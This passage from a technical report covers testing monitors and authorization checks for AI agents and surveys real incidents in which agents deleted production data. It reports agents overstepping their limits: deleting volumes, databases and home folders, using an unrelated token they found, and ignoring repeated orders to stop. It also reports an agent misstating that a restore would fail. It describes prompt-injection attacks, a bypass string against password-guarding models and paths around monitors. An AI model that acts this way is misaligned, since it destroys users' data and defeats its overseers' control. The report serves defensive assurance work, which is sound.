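Design B fails in both states. An ordinary test, in which the notes match the record, would cover only the first and third rows, where the two designs behave identically. Testing with vol-17 would also miss the fault, because *Granted* and *StateFits* are false for it and design B would refuse regardless of the notes. To test one condition, the assessor has to make all the others true.

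Before running anything, the assessor can list every field that $P$ reads and find out who can write to each one. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes one fault to look for, a field called recipient_confirmed that the text of an email can set.

A mistaken belief can also enter an agent's context through a summary. When a long session fills the context, the agent's software has a model summarize the earlier turns (compaction). Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user. They then tested Progent, which derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. The user had stated which account the rent should go to, and a planted notice gave a different one as plain data.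 When Progent worked from the summary instead of the user's own words, the share of cases in which its rules allowed payment to the notice's account rose from zero to 91% with one model writing the rules and to 59% with another.

A better summary would not reliably solve this. Let $p_L$ be the chance that a system allows an account from a legitimate record and $p_A$ the chance that it allows one from a forged record. Fei and colleagues proved that if the system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part,

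$$p_L - p_A \leq \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

The right-hand side measures how different legitimate and forged records look, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If a forged record looks identical to a legitimate one, the system must treat them alike. The proposed solution is a gate that authenticates the user's messages on arrival and passes only those to Progent, while the agent still reads the summary.

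### Looking for routes around the monitor

A belief-change test covers only requests that reach the monitor. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths from an agent's decision to an effect, including tool calls, background processes, scheduled jobs and direct network connections. The software runs 15 fixed actions, which cover four of these paths, while a sensor in the operating system's kernel records what happens. The software labels each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something other than the policy, such as a network filter.

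In one configuration, the agent's own software checked tool calls and Microsoft's toolkit added a gateway. Together they checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control inside the kernel, checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls.

Two of their precautions are worth copying. They start measuring only after the monitor has refused a test action and logged the refusal, because a monitor that is still starting up would look like one that misses everything. They also count a refusal only if the kernel's record confirms that the action didn't happen. The storage company's assessor could create a dummy volume, try to delete it through the tool, a script, a scheduled job and a second agent, and then read the storage service's log instead of the monitor's. "Checked" means only that an action went through a checkpoint, so the assessor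 still has to test whether the checkpoint's decision was right.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds. The faults in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) include timeouts, partial outages, outdated caches, malformed data and reordered memory. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also overrides a safety check's verdict, letting through a request the check should block. A monitor that should fail closed passes the test if no fault leads to an effect without a recorded permission.

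The assessor also needs to know whether the tests would detect a defect. Shaw planted defects in Oathpost to test this. One defect removed the arguments from a request before it reached the decision service. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision stayed the same because the policy didn't depend on the missing arguments, so only comparing the requests revealed the loss. If the company later added a rule about one of those arguments, the rule would not work.

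Shaw also made 149 small changes, one at a time, to the code that translates actions into requests. The tests missed 73 of them. Some of those 73 had no effect on behavior, but others deleted the field that records whose authority the agent is acting on. Shaw's hand-written cases had also missed the bug with enormous numbers, which appeared only when Shaw added 1,360 generated cases.

Other tests concern timing. The assessor should withdraw a grant before the request, while the approver is deciding, while the deletion waits in a queue, and between the final check and the write. Messages can also arrive twice or in the wrong order. Fei and colleagues showed that their gate needs three separate checks: authentication to reject forged messages, a record of the order to reject replayed messages, and a count to reject a history that omits a later cancellation. An assessor can try all three attacks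 on any system that derives permissions from messages.

### Harmless twins

A monitor that refuses everything would pass every test for harmful effects. Each trap therefore needs a harmless twin, a request that is as similar as possible but should succeed:

| Test | Trap | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The notes mention an approval that doesn't exist | The approval exists, but the notes omit it |
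| Outage | A deletion arrives while the approval record is offline | The same deletion arrives after the record is back |
| Malformed input | A request contains an enormous number | A request contains the largest number the policy allows |
| Revocation | The engineer withdraws the grant while the deletion is queued | The engineer withdraws another agent's grant |
| Repetition | The agent sends one approved deletion twice | The agent sends two deletions, each with its own approval |
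| Reordering | An old approval arrives again after its cancellation | A new approval arrives after the cancellation |

For each pair, the design earns a point only if it stops the trap and allows the twin. With 50 pairs, a monitor that refuses everything gets half of the 100 requests right but scores zero.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to test with traps alone. On a benchmark called DTap, its monitor reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents read-only permission. On another benchmark, where the policy allowed the writes that the tasks needed, completion fell only from 72.7% to 70.9% when the monitor's refusals included explanations. An assessor should therefore test the company's actual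 policy as well as the software.

The method works for human approvers too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with a display designed to show consequences. Their approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. With a plain log containing the same facts as the display, participants approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, so most of the improvement came from the added information. The difference between the log and the display could be due to chance.

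### What a proof adds

A test covers only the stories and requests that the assessor tries. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case that fits its assumptions, and a program called a proof assistant can check each step.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) applies this to agents that might leak private data after reading an attacker's text. A trusted planner fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call. Ordinary noninterference is too strict for such an agent because it may be designed to reveal some private data. For example, a calendar assistant may send the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting.

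Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Two runs $r_1$ and $r_2$ with different secrets form a leak if the attacker sends the same text in both and sees different results:

$$\text{Act}(r_1) = \text{Act}(r_2) \;\wedge\; \text{Obs}(r_1) \neq \text{Obs}(r_2)$$

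The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every pair of secrets that the agent leaks, possibly in response to a different text. Suppose an email tricks the agent into sending the calendar. This is acceptable because the reference agent would also send it in response to an honest meeting request. The agent fails if the email also gets it to send a password reset code, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

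Dongol proved verdicts for 25 small example agents, including these:

| Design | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent can still fetch web pages after reading the attacker's email | Leaks |
| The monitor withdraws that tool when the agent reads the email | Secure |
| The agent gives up its sending tool only after reading the email | Leaks |
| The user approves the next use of the sending tool | Leaks |
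| The user approves one exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can observe timing |
| The software marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it | Leaks if the model obeys anyway |

The fourth and fifth verdicts support tying approvals to exact actions. The timing leak arises because an injected message can go out only if it is identical to the approved one. If it goes out early, the attacker learns that the private text matches the approved message. Each proof of a leak specifies the attacker's text, two secrets and the difference the attacker would see, so an assessor can turn it into a test.

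A general theorem covers the second row. Every plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked them. The proofs and definitions total about 31,600 lines.

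The theorems apply to a real system only if it meets seven assumptions, which can serve as a checklist:

- A trusted program runs the plan, so the model can't skip steps.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the monitor.
- Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
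- A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text.
- The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations is not a trusted source.

Relative security covers only leaks. A follow-up paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), also covers unwanted actions. It requires that the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs, could have produced the same sequence of effects. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains malicious instructions. If the agent follows an instruction to pay an additional person, it fails the requirement, because the reference agent makes only one payment. If it follows an instruction to change the payee, it passes, because an invoice that simply named the other payee would have had the same result. The storage company would probably regard the redirected payment as a serious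 failure, so it would also need a rule that takes the payee's account from its vendor records.

The follow-up also shows the danger of relying on a model's belief instead of a check. In recordings of an online game, models guarded accounts with secret access codes. Dongol selected 43 defenses because one input, the words "correct password" in square brackets, got past them. When ordinary software compared that input with the access code, it refused access.

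### Proofs, bounded checks and trials

All of Dongol's verdicts for agents are about models of systems, and a deployed system may differ from its model. In *PerMIT* (2026), a computer checked the theorems, but no computer has checked the argument that the computer's version of the system matches the paper's.

A proof about the running code closes part of this gap, as with Agenra's verified core. Sankar and colleagues proved that their monitor's decision code allows only calls that satisfy the written policy. The result still depends on accurate data about the environment, a correct policy, and every consequential call passing through the monitor.

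A bounded check examines every state up to a size limit, so it can miss a failure that needs a larger state. MemTX's check covered 5.5 million states. A benchmark trial covers only the cases tried, such as Cordon's 45 workflows, but it can reveal problems that a proof's assumptions exclude, such as a tool that nobody connected to the monitor.

### How little a clean record can show

A test with no failures is easy to overrate. If a design fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

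$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Cordon stopped all 45 harmful workflows, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to $3/45$, or about one in 15. The predicate guard allowed no unsafe write in 3,520 trials, so the upper limit on its failure rate is $3/3{,}520$, or about one in 1,170. But the guard could have failed only in the 1,600 trials where a harmful change occurred, so the limit per harmful change is about one in 530.

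Even that figure assumes independent trials that resemble real use. The 3,520 trials were sixteen operations repeated 220 times each. If each operation always passes or always fails, the repeats add no information, and the evidence is closer to sixteen trials, with a limit of nearly one in five. Shaw also got identical outcomes from repeated runs of the same cases, which shows that the results are reproducible but adds no new cases. The 3,520 trials also left out the five unlisted dangers, which the guard never stopped.

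A company can't rely on testing the agent alone. The storage company's break-even point for unchecked deletions was one wrong volume in five million. By the same rule, the company would need about 15 million independent deletions without a mistake to show that the agent is that reliable.

### What a passing design can still get wrong

A design can pass all of these tests and still allow harm in several ways:

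- The rules may permit a harmful action. *Local Allow, Global Deny* describes agents whose calls each pass a check but together exceed what the user authorized. The assessor can look for this by testing whole tasks as well as single calls.
- A rule may be missing, as with the test results on vol-18. *CAGE* (2026) proves that if a safe situation and an unsafe one differ only in something a rule can't see, the rule either allows harm or blocks good work.
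- The authoritative record may be false. The computer-checked proofs in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) don't show that an approval service records approvals correctly. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) similarly notes that a valid proof of authorization is not evidence that a claim is true. An assessor can compare a sample of records with the people and machines they describe.
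- A refusal may reveal information. In one of Dongol's examples, the monitor allows an internal tool only if a private setting is on. An attacker who can see whether the monitor refuses the tool learns the setting. The storage company can tell its agent that vol-17 holds live orders, but it should keep that reason out of messages that outsiders can read.
- Text alone can do harm. For example, most of the agents that Hossen's gate blocked told the user to approve the access personally. Displaying an answer can also cause an effect. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put private data into an image's web address, and the user's software sent the data out when it loaded the image. The monitor has to treat loading that image as an effect, but no check on effects can stop a person from acting on bad advice.

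## How deployments have broken down

To learn from a real incident, a builder needs to know what the agent believed, what was true, which check was missing or failed, what damage followed, and which measure would have stopped it. The agent's belief is usually the hardest to establish. After a loss, people often ask the agent why it acted, but the model composes its answer after the event and can give a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The commands the agent ran, and anything it wrote before running them, are better evidence. Even those may not show whether the agent was sure a database was disposable or never considered the question.

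### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes, and ran into a credential mismatch.
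2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for a key and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request with the token. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data.

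The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The deletion request fits that explanation, but an agent that had never thought about environments would have sent the same request. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or to search unrelated files for a token, so it overstepped its instructions regardless of what it believed about the volume.

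Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the request but differs from Crane's on other points:

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could customers limit a token? | No, every token had full power | Yes, to a workspace, a project or an environment, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Did the backups survive? | No, Railway stored them in the deleted volume | Yes, Railway also kept copies elsewhere, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
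| Could a customer undo a deletion? | No | Yes, for 48 hours if they used the dashboard, but not if a program sent the request |

Crane's and Railway's accounts of the backups are compatible, because Crane described the backups that customers can see and Railway described a second set for disasters. Crane was wrong that no narrower kind of token existed, but the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects they cover, not in which operations they allow. If PocketOS needed the token to manage its production domains, even a token limited to the production environment might have let the agent delete the volume.

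Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said this took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The deletion caused an outage of more than 30 hours and a weekend of manual work, but no permanent loss of data. PocketOS couldn't have counted on this recovery, since it didn't know the second set of backups existed.

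Several measures could have changed the outcome:

| Measure | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A field such as confirm=true | Probably not, because the agent could have filled it in |
| A token limited to staging | Yes, if the production volume was outside staging |
| A token limited to managing domains | Yes |
| A check by Railway that no production service uses the volume | Yes |
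| An approval tied to the exact volume | Only if the approver recognized the volume as production |
| A 48-hour delay before erasing the data | No, but PocketOS could have undone it |

Railway now delays every volume deletion, however the request arrives. It had already built the delay but had attached it to the dashboard instead of to the deletion itself. This was a failure of complete mediation, because requests through an older API bypassed the delay.

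The fix protects against the deletion of a volume, but not against every deletion of data inside one. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that the cases differed because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps snapshots for restoring deleted volumes.

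### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

In February 2026 Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until instructed. In a post reproduced by Willison, Yue wrote that the same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent's software compacted the context, and the instruction was lost.

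Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete mail in bulk, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on, and over the next three minutes told the agent three times to stop, but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

After the compaction, the agent's context probably described a cleanup but no longer included the requirement that Yue approve it. This is Yue's explanation, and it fits what happened, but only the text of the summary could confirm it. Either way, the only safeguard against deletion was a sentence in the context. The agent had permission to delete messages from the mailbox, and no record outside the agent showed that Yue hadn't approved any of these deletions. Cerruti and colleagues measured how often an agent's memory gains a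 false permission, and losing a restriction has the same result.

A key that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss. Yue could then have approved an exact list of messages for a separate program to delete. The successful trial on the test inbox did not reveal the problem because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Builders should therefore run such trials with enough material to fill the context at least once.

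The attempts to stop the agent failed for a similar reason. Each one was another message, so it could work only if the model read and obeyed it. A stop control should change the authoritative state $s$ instead. If a button on Yue's phone had revoked the agent's access to the mailbox, the agent's next attempt to delete an email would have failed.

### A production database in the wrong field

Prisma is a tool that developers use to change the structure of a database. Some of its commands need a "shadow database", a disposable second database in which Prisma replays earlier changes to work out what the structure should be. Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but with some hosting companies the user has to supply an address. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete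 Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog.

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal project's production database and let it repair the database's structure, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two database structures, but it gave the production address as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

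The agent may have mistaken the production database for a disposable one. Or it may have known which database it was and wrongly assumed that a comparison would only read from it. The command would have looked the same either way. The evidence for the case is thin, since the entry relies on the developer's Reddit post and two articles that retell it. One of the articles dates the incident to early August, but Madden had already described what appears to be the same loss on 30 July.

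Prisma already had a safeguard against agents. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* announced that the software would detect popular coding agents and stop them from running its reset command without explicit permission. It isn't known which version this developer used, but a guard on the reset command doesn't stop a comparison command from emptying a database. Like Railway's delay, the safeguard covered only one way of deleting data.

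According to Madden, the new version of Prisma has neither a reset command nor a shadow database. Each database carries a marker that records the version of its structure, and each set of changes specifies the version it starts from. If the two don't match, Prisma doesn't apply the changes. This version guard covers a whole database and would stop many changes aimed at the wrong one. It wouldn't stop a change meant for a recent copy of production from running on production itself, because both would have the same marker.

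Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent with the production key from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans a service that holds the key and makes the changes for the agent. The developer could already have had much of that protection by giving the agent only a key to a test database.

### Replit, Claude Code and Kiro

Three more incidents fit the same scheme:

| | Replit, July 2025 | Claude Code, September 2026 | Kiro, December 2025 |
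|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent belief | Unclear | 614 links were ordinary folders | Deleting and recreating an environment was the best fix |
| What was true | The database was live, and the user had ordered a freeze on changes | The links led to the developer's working files | A service that customers used depended on the environment |
| Missing or failed check | Nothing enforced the freeze | Nothing checked where the links led | The engineer's role was too broad, and no second person approved the change |
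| Damage | Data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, later recovered | 48,218 working files and the project's history | A service interruption of 13 hours |
| Measure that would have helped | No production key for the agent | A check of each file's real location | A narrower role, or a second approval |

In the Replit case, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the company's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, an explanation that nobody can verify. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the earlier data wouldn't work, but he restored it anyway. Another user might have believed the agent and given up, so information about recovery should come from the service that holds the backups. Replit's chief executive announced a planning-only mode, better recovery and an automatic separation of development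 databases from production ones. The separation matters most, because it works even if the agent ignores a freeze.

The developer in the Claude Code case had asked the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project and began by deleting the old copy, which contained Windows junctions, links that look like folders but point somewhere else. The agent followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, when only about 7,300 should have been deleted. This took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

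Leong's monitor was built for this problem and works out where a link leads before it allows a deletion. A limit on how many files the agent could delete would also have helped, since it deleted more than seven times as many as it should have. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, yurukusa's community list of such losses, includes an earlier report of the same fault, in which an agent deleted every user's folder on a Windows machine through a junction.

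The project's Git history could not be used to recover the files because it was stored on the same computer, and the agent deleted most of it too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. Something similar happened to DataTalksClub, which runs online courses. *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, by deepakness, quotes a post in which the club reported that a single infrastructure command had removed two and a half years of students' work and the automatic snapshots. For the same reason, the storage company's agent must not be able to delete snapshots.

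The cause of the Kiro incident is disputed. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions.

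Amazon and the newspaper agree that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, and that Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same damage. But broad permissions do harm only when someone or something uses them badly, and by the newspaper's account the agent did so here. It is also unclear whether the agent believed anything false, since it may have known exactly what it was deleting and misjudged the consequences.

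Amazon also told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. This default evidently didn't prevent the deletion, though neither side has said whether someone had changed the setting or approved the action.

The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon first said that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one didn't affect a customer-facing cloud service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier incident was purely internal, but outsiders can't confirm that because Amazon never published its internal report (TechRadar, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*).

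### Checks that existed and still failed

Railway's delay and Prisma's guard worked as designed but covered only one route. In other cases, the check itself was faulty.

**Cursor's read-only mode did not reliably prevent changes.** Cursor markets its Plan Mode as restricting the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane reports that in December 2025 an agent in this mode deleted files and shut down programs that were running. The user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. Crane was in a dispute with Cursor when he wrote this, but the acknowledgment makes the basic claim credible. A mode is reliably read-only if the software removes every tool and key that would let the agent write. An assessor can test this by asking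 the agent to create a harmless file while the mode is on.

Many database tools stop before a destructive change and print a message naming the option that skips the check. Like a confirm=true parameter, that option lets an agent approve its own change. Madden describes an agent that was asked to add one field to a database and ended up dropping 87 tables. The project's settings pointed to production, and the tool didn't check for this. Refusal messages should name a safe way to proceed instead of the override.

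In July 2026, several users of OpenAI's Codex reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their home folders, which hold most of a person's files. On Unix-like systems, the variable HOME holds the address of this folder. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to point HOME at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This can happen if, for example, the new setting applies to one command but not the next, so a cleanup command that names HOME refers to the original folder again. The text of the cleanup command is the same whichever folder HOME refers to, so a check has to look at the address the computer will actually use.

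Most of these users had turned off the sandbox and the automatic review, so no check was in place to stop a deletion. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, OpenAI planned to give the model new instructions, encourage users to choose safer modes, and add more safeguards to the software around the model. Only the added safeguards could stop a deletion that the model has already decided on.

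In *Bad news* (August 2026), Sebastien Guillemot described asking Claude to build a system for clearing out temporary files. One of the models involved noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could lead to a deletion elsewhere, so it wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to refuse anything outside that folder. To prove that the script worked, the model told it to delete Guillemot's home folder. The script deleted nearly everything except the temporary files. Guillemot recovered much of the work from online copies and fragments on the disk.

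In this incident, the agent's false belief was about the check. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the failure to two uses of the same variable name. It adds that an automatic switch to an older model may have contributed, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether the newer model would have done better. Testing was a good idea, but running the test on an empty folder created for the purpose would have revealed the same bug without losing any data.

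**An approver tied to one model version.** According to the same community list, Claude Code's automatic approver was tied to one model version and stopped working properly when Anthropic released the next, and more than 23 losses followed within three days in April 2026. The list is a weak source, and the claim needs confirmation from Anthropic or from logs. After every model change, an assessor can easily test for this fault by sending a request that the approver must refuse and checking that it still does.

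**A guardrail that blocked the stop command.** The CyberSec Guru, a security website, describes a Claude Code deletion that ran in the background for four minutes. The agent noticed that files were vanishing and issued commands to kill the process, but according to the site the guardrails "protected the command". The drive physically erased the data, so recovery software found the file names but only zeros in place of the contents. This is one secondhand account, but the fault is plausible. A monitor that treats stopping a process as dangerous may allow a deletion and then block the attempt to stop it. A builder can avoid this by authorizing the agent in advance to stop any process that the authoritative record shows the agent started.

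### What incident counts can show

A count of incidents depends on much more than how safe agents are. If agents carry out $N$ tasks, a share $q$ of these tasks causes a loss, and people publicly report a share $r$ of the losses, the expected number of reports is

$$N \cdot q \cdot r$$

If reports of agents' mistakes double in a year, agents may have become less careful, but people may also have used them twice as much or become more willing to post about the mistakes. Nobody publishes how much agents in general are used or what share of their mistakes is reported. OpenAI called the Codex deletions extremely rare without giving a rate.

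Incident counts don't include blocked actions. A monitor that stops a thousand wrong deletions and misses one produces a single report, the same as an unmonitored agent that makes only one mistake. Harm caused by refusals is also likely to go uncounted. If a monitor that fails closed keeps an agent from restarting a crashed service, the company will probably record an ordinary outage.

The losses that become public are unusually visible. Every case here involves deletion or an outage, which people notice within minutes. If an agent emails the wrong customer or changes the wrong number in a record, the mistake may go unnoticed for months. Small losses also attract little attention. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on a Google forum, a developer described losing an entire database while using the coding tool Antigravity. The app had only a few active clients, so the developer began recovering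 the information by hand. Crane's post, by contrast, had more than 6.8 million views within days.

Incident databases can also count one source several times or keep an early version of events. All three reports for Incident 1676 go back to one Reddit post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and several other outlets repeated a story that goes back to a post no longer online. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists significant data loss at PocketOS, although Railway recovered the data.

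It is tempting to use incidents to show that a safeguard works. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, observes that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or approval prompts, and names three developers who lost data. Sottiaux was more cautious and said only that the deletions were most common without those protections. How much Vaughan's observation shows depends on how many people work without protection. Suppose the sandbox made no difference. If a quarter of sessions ran without it, the chance that three independent reports would all come from those sessions is

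$$0.25^3 \approx 0.016$$

which would be good evidence that the sandbox helps. If 80% of sessions ran without it, the chance would be about 51%, and the three reports would show almost nothing. Many users do switch off their protections, so the higher figure isn't absurd. A sandbox may also reduce a disaster to the loss of one project folder, which fewer people would report.

Incident reports are most useful for finding faults. One credible case shows that a fault can occur, and builders can use repeated cases with the same mechanism, such as deletions through links, to decide what to test first. But a company needs its own records to find out how often its agent is wrong. The storage company could log every deletion the agent requests, including those the monitor refuses. An engineer could then check random samples of the allowed and refused requests to estimate $q$ and the rate of benign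 blocks.
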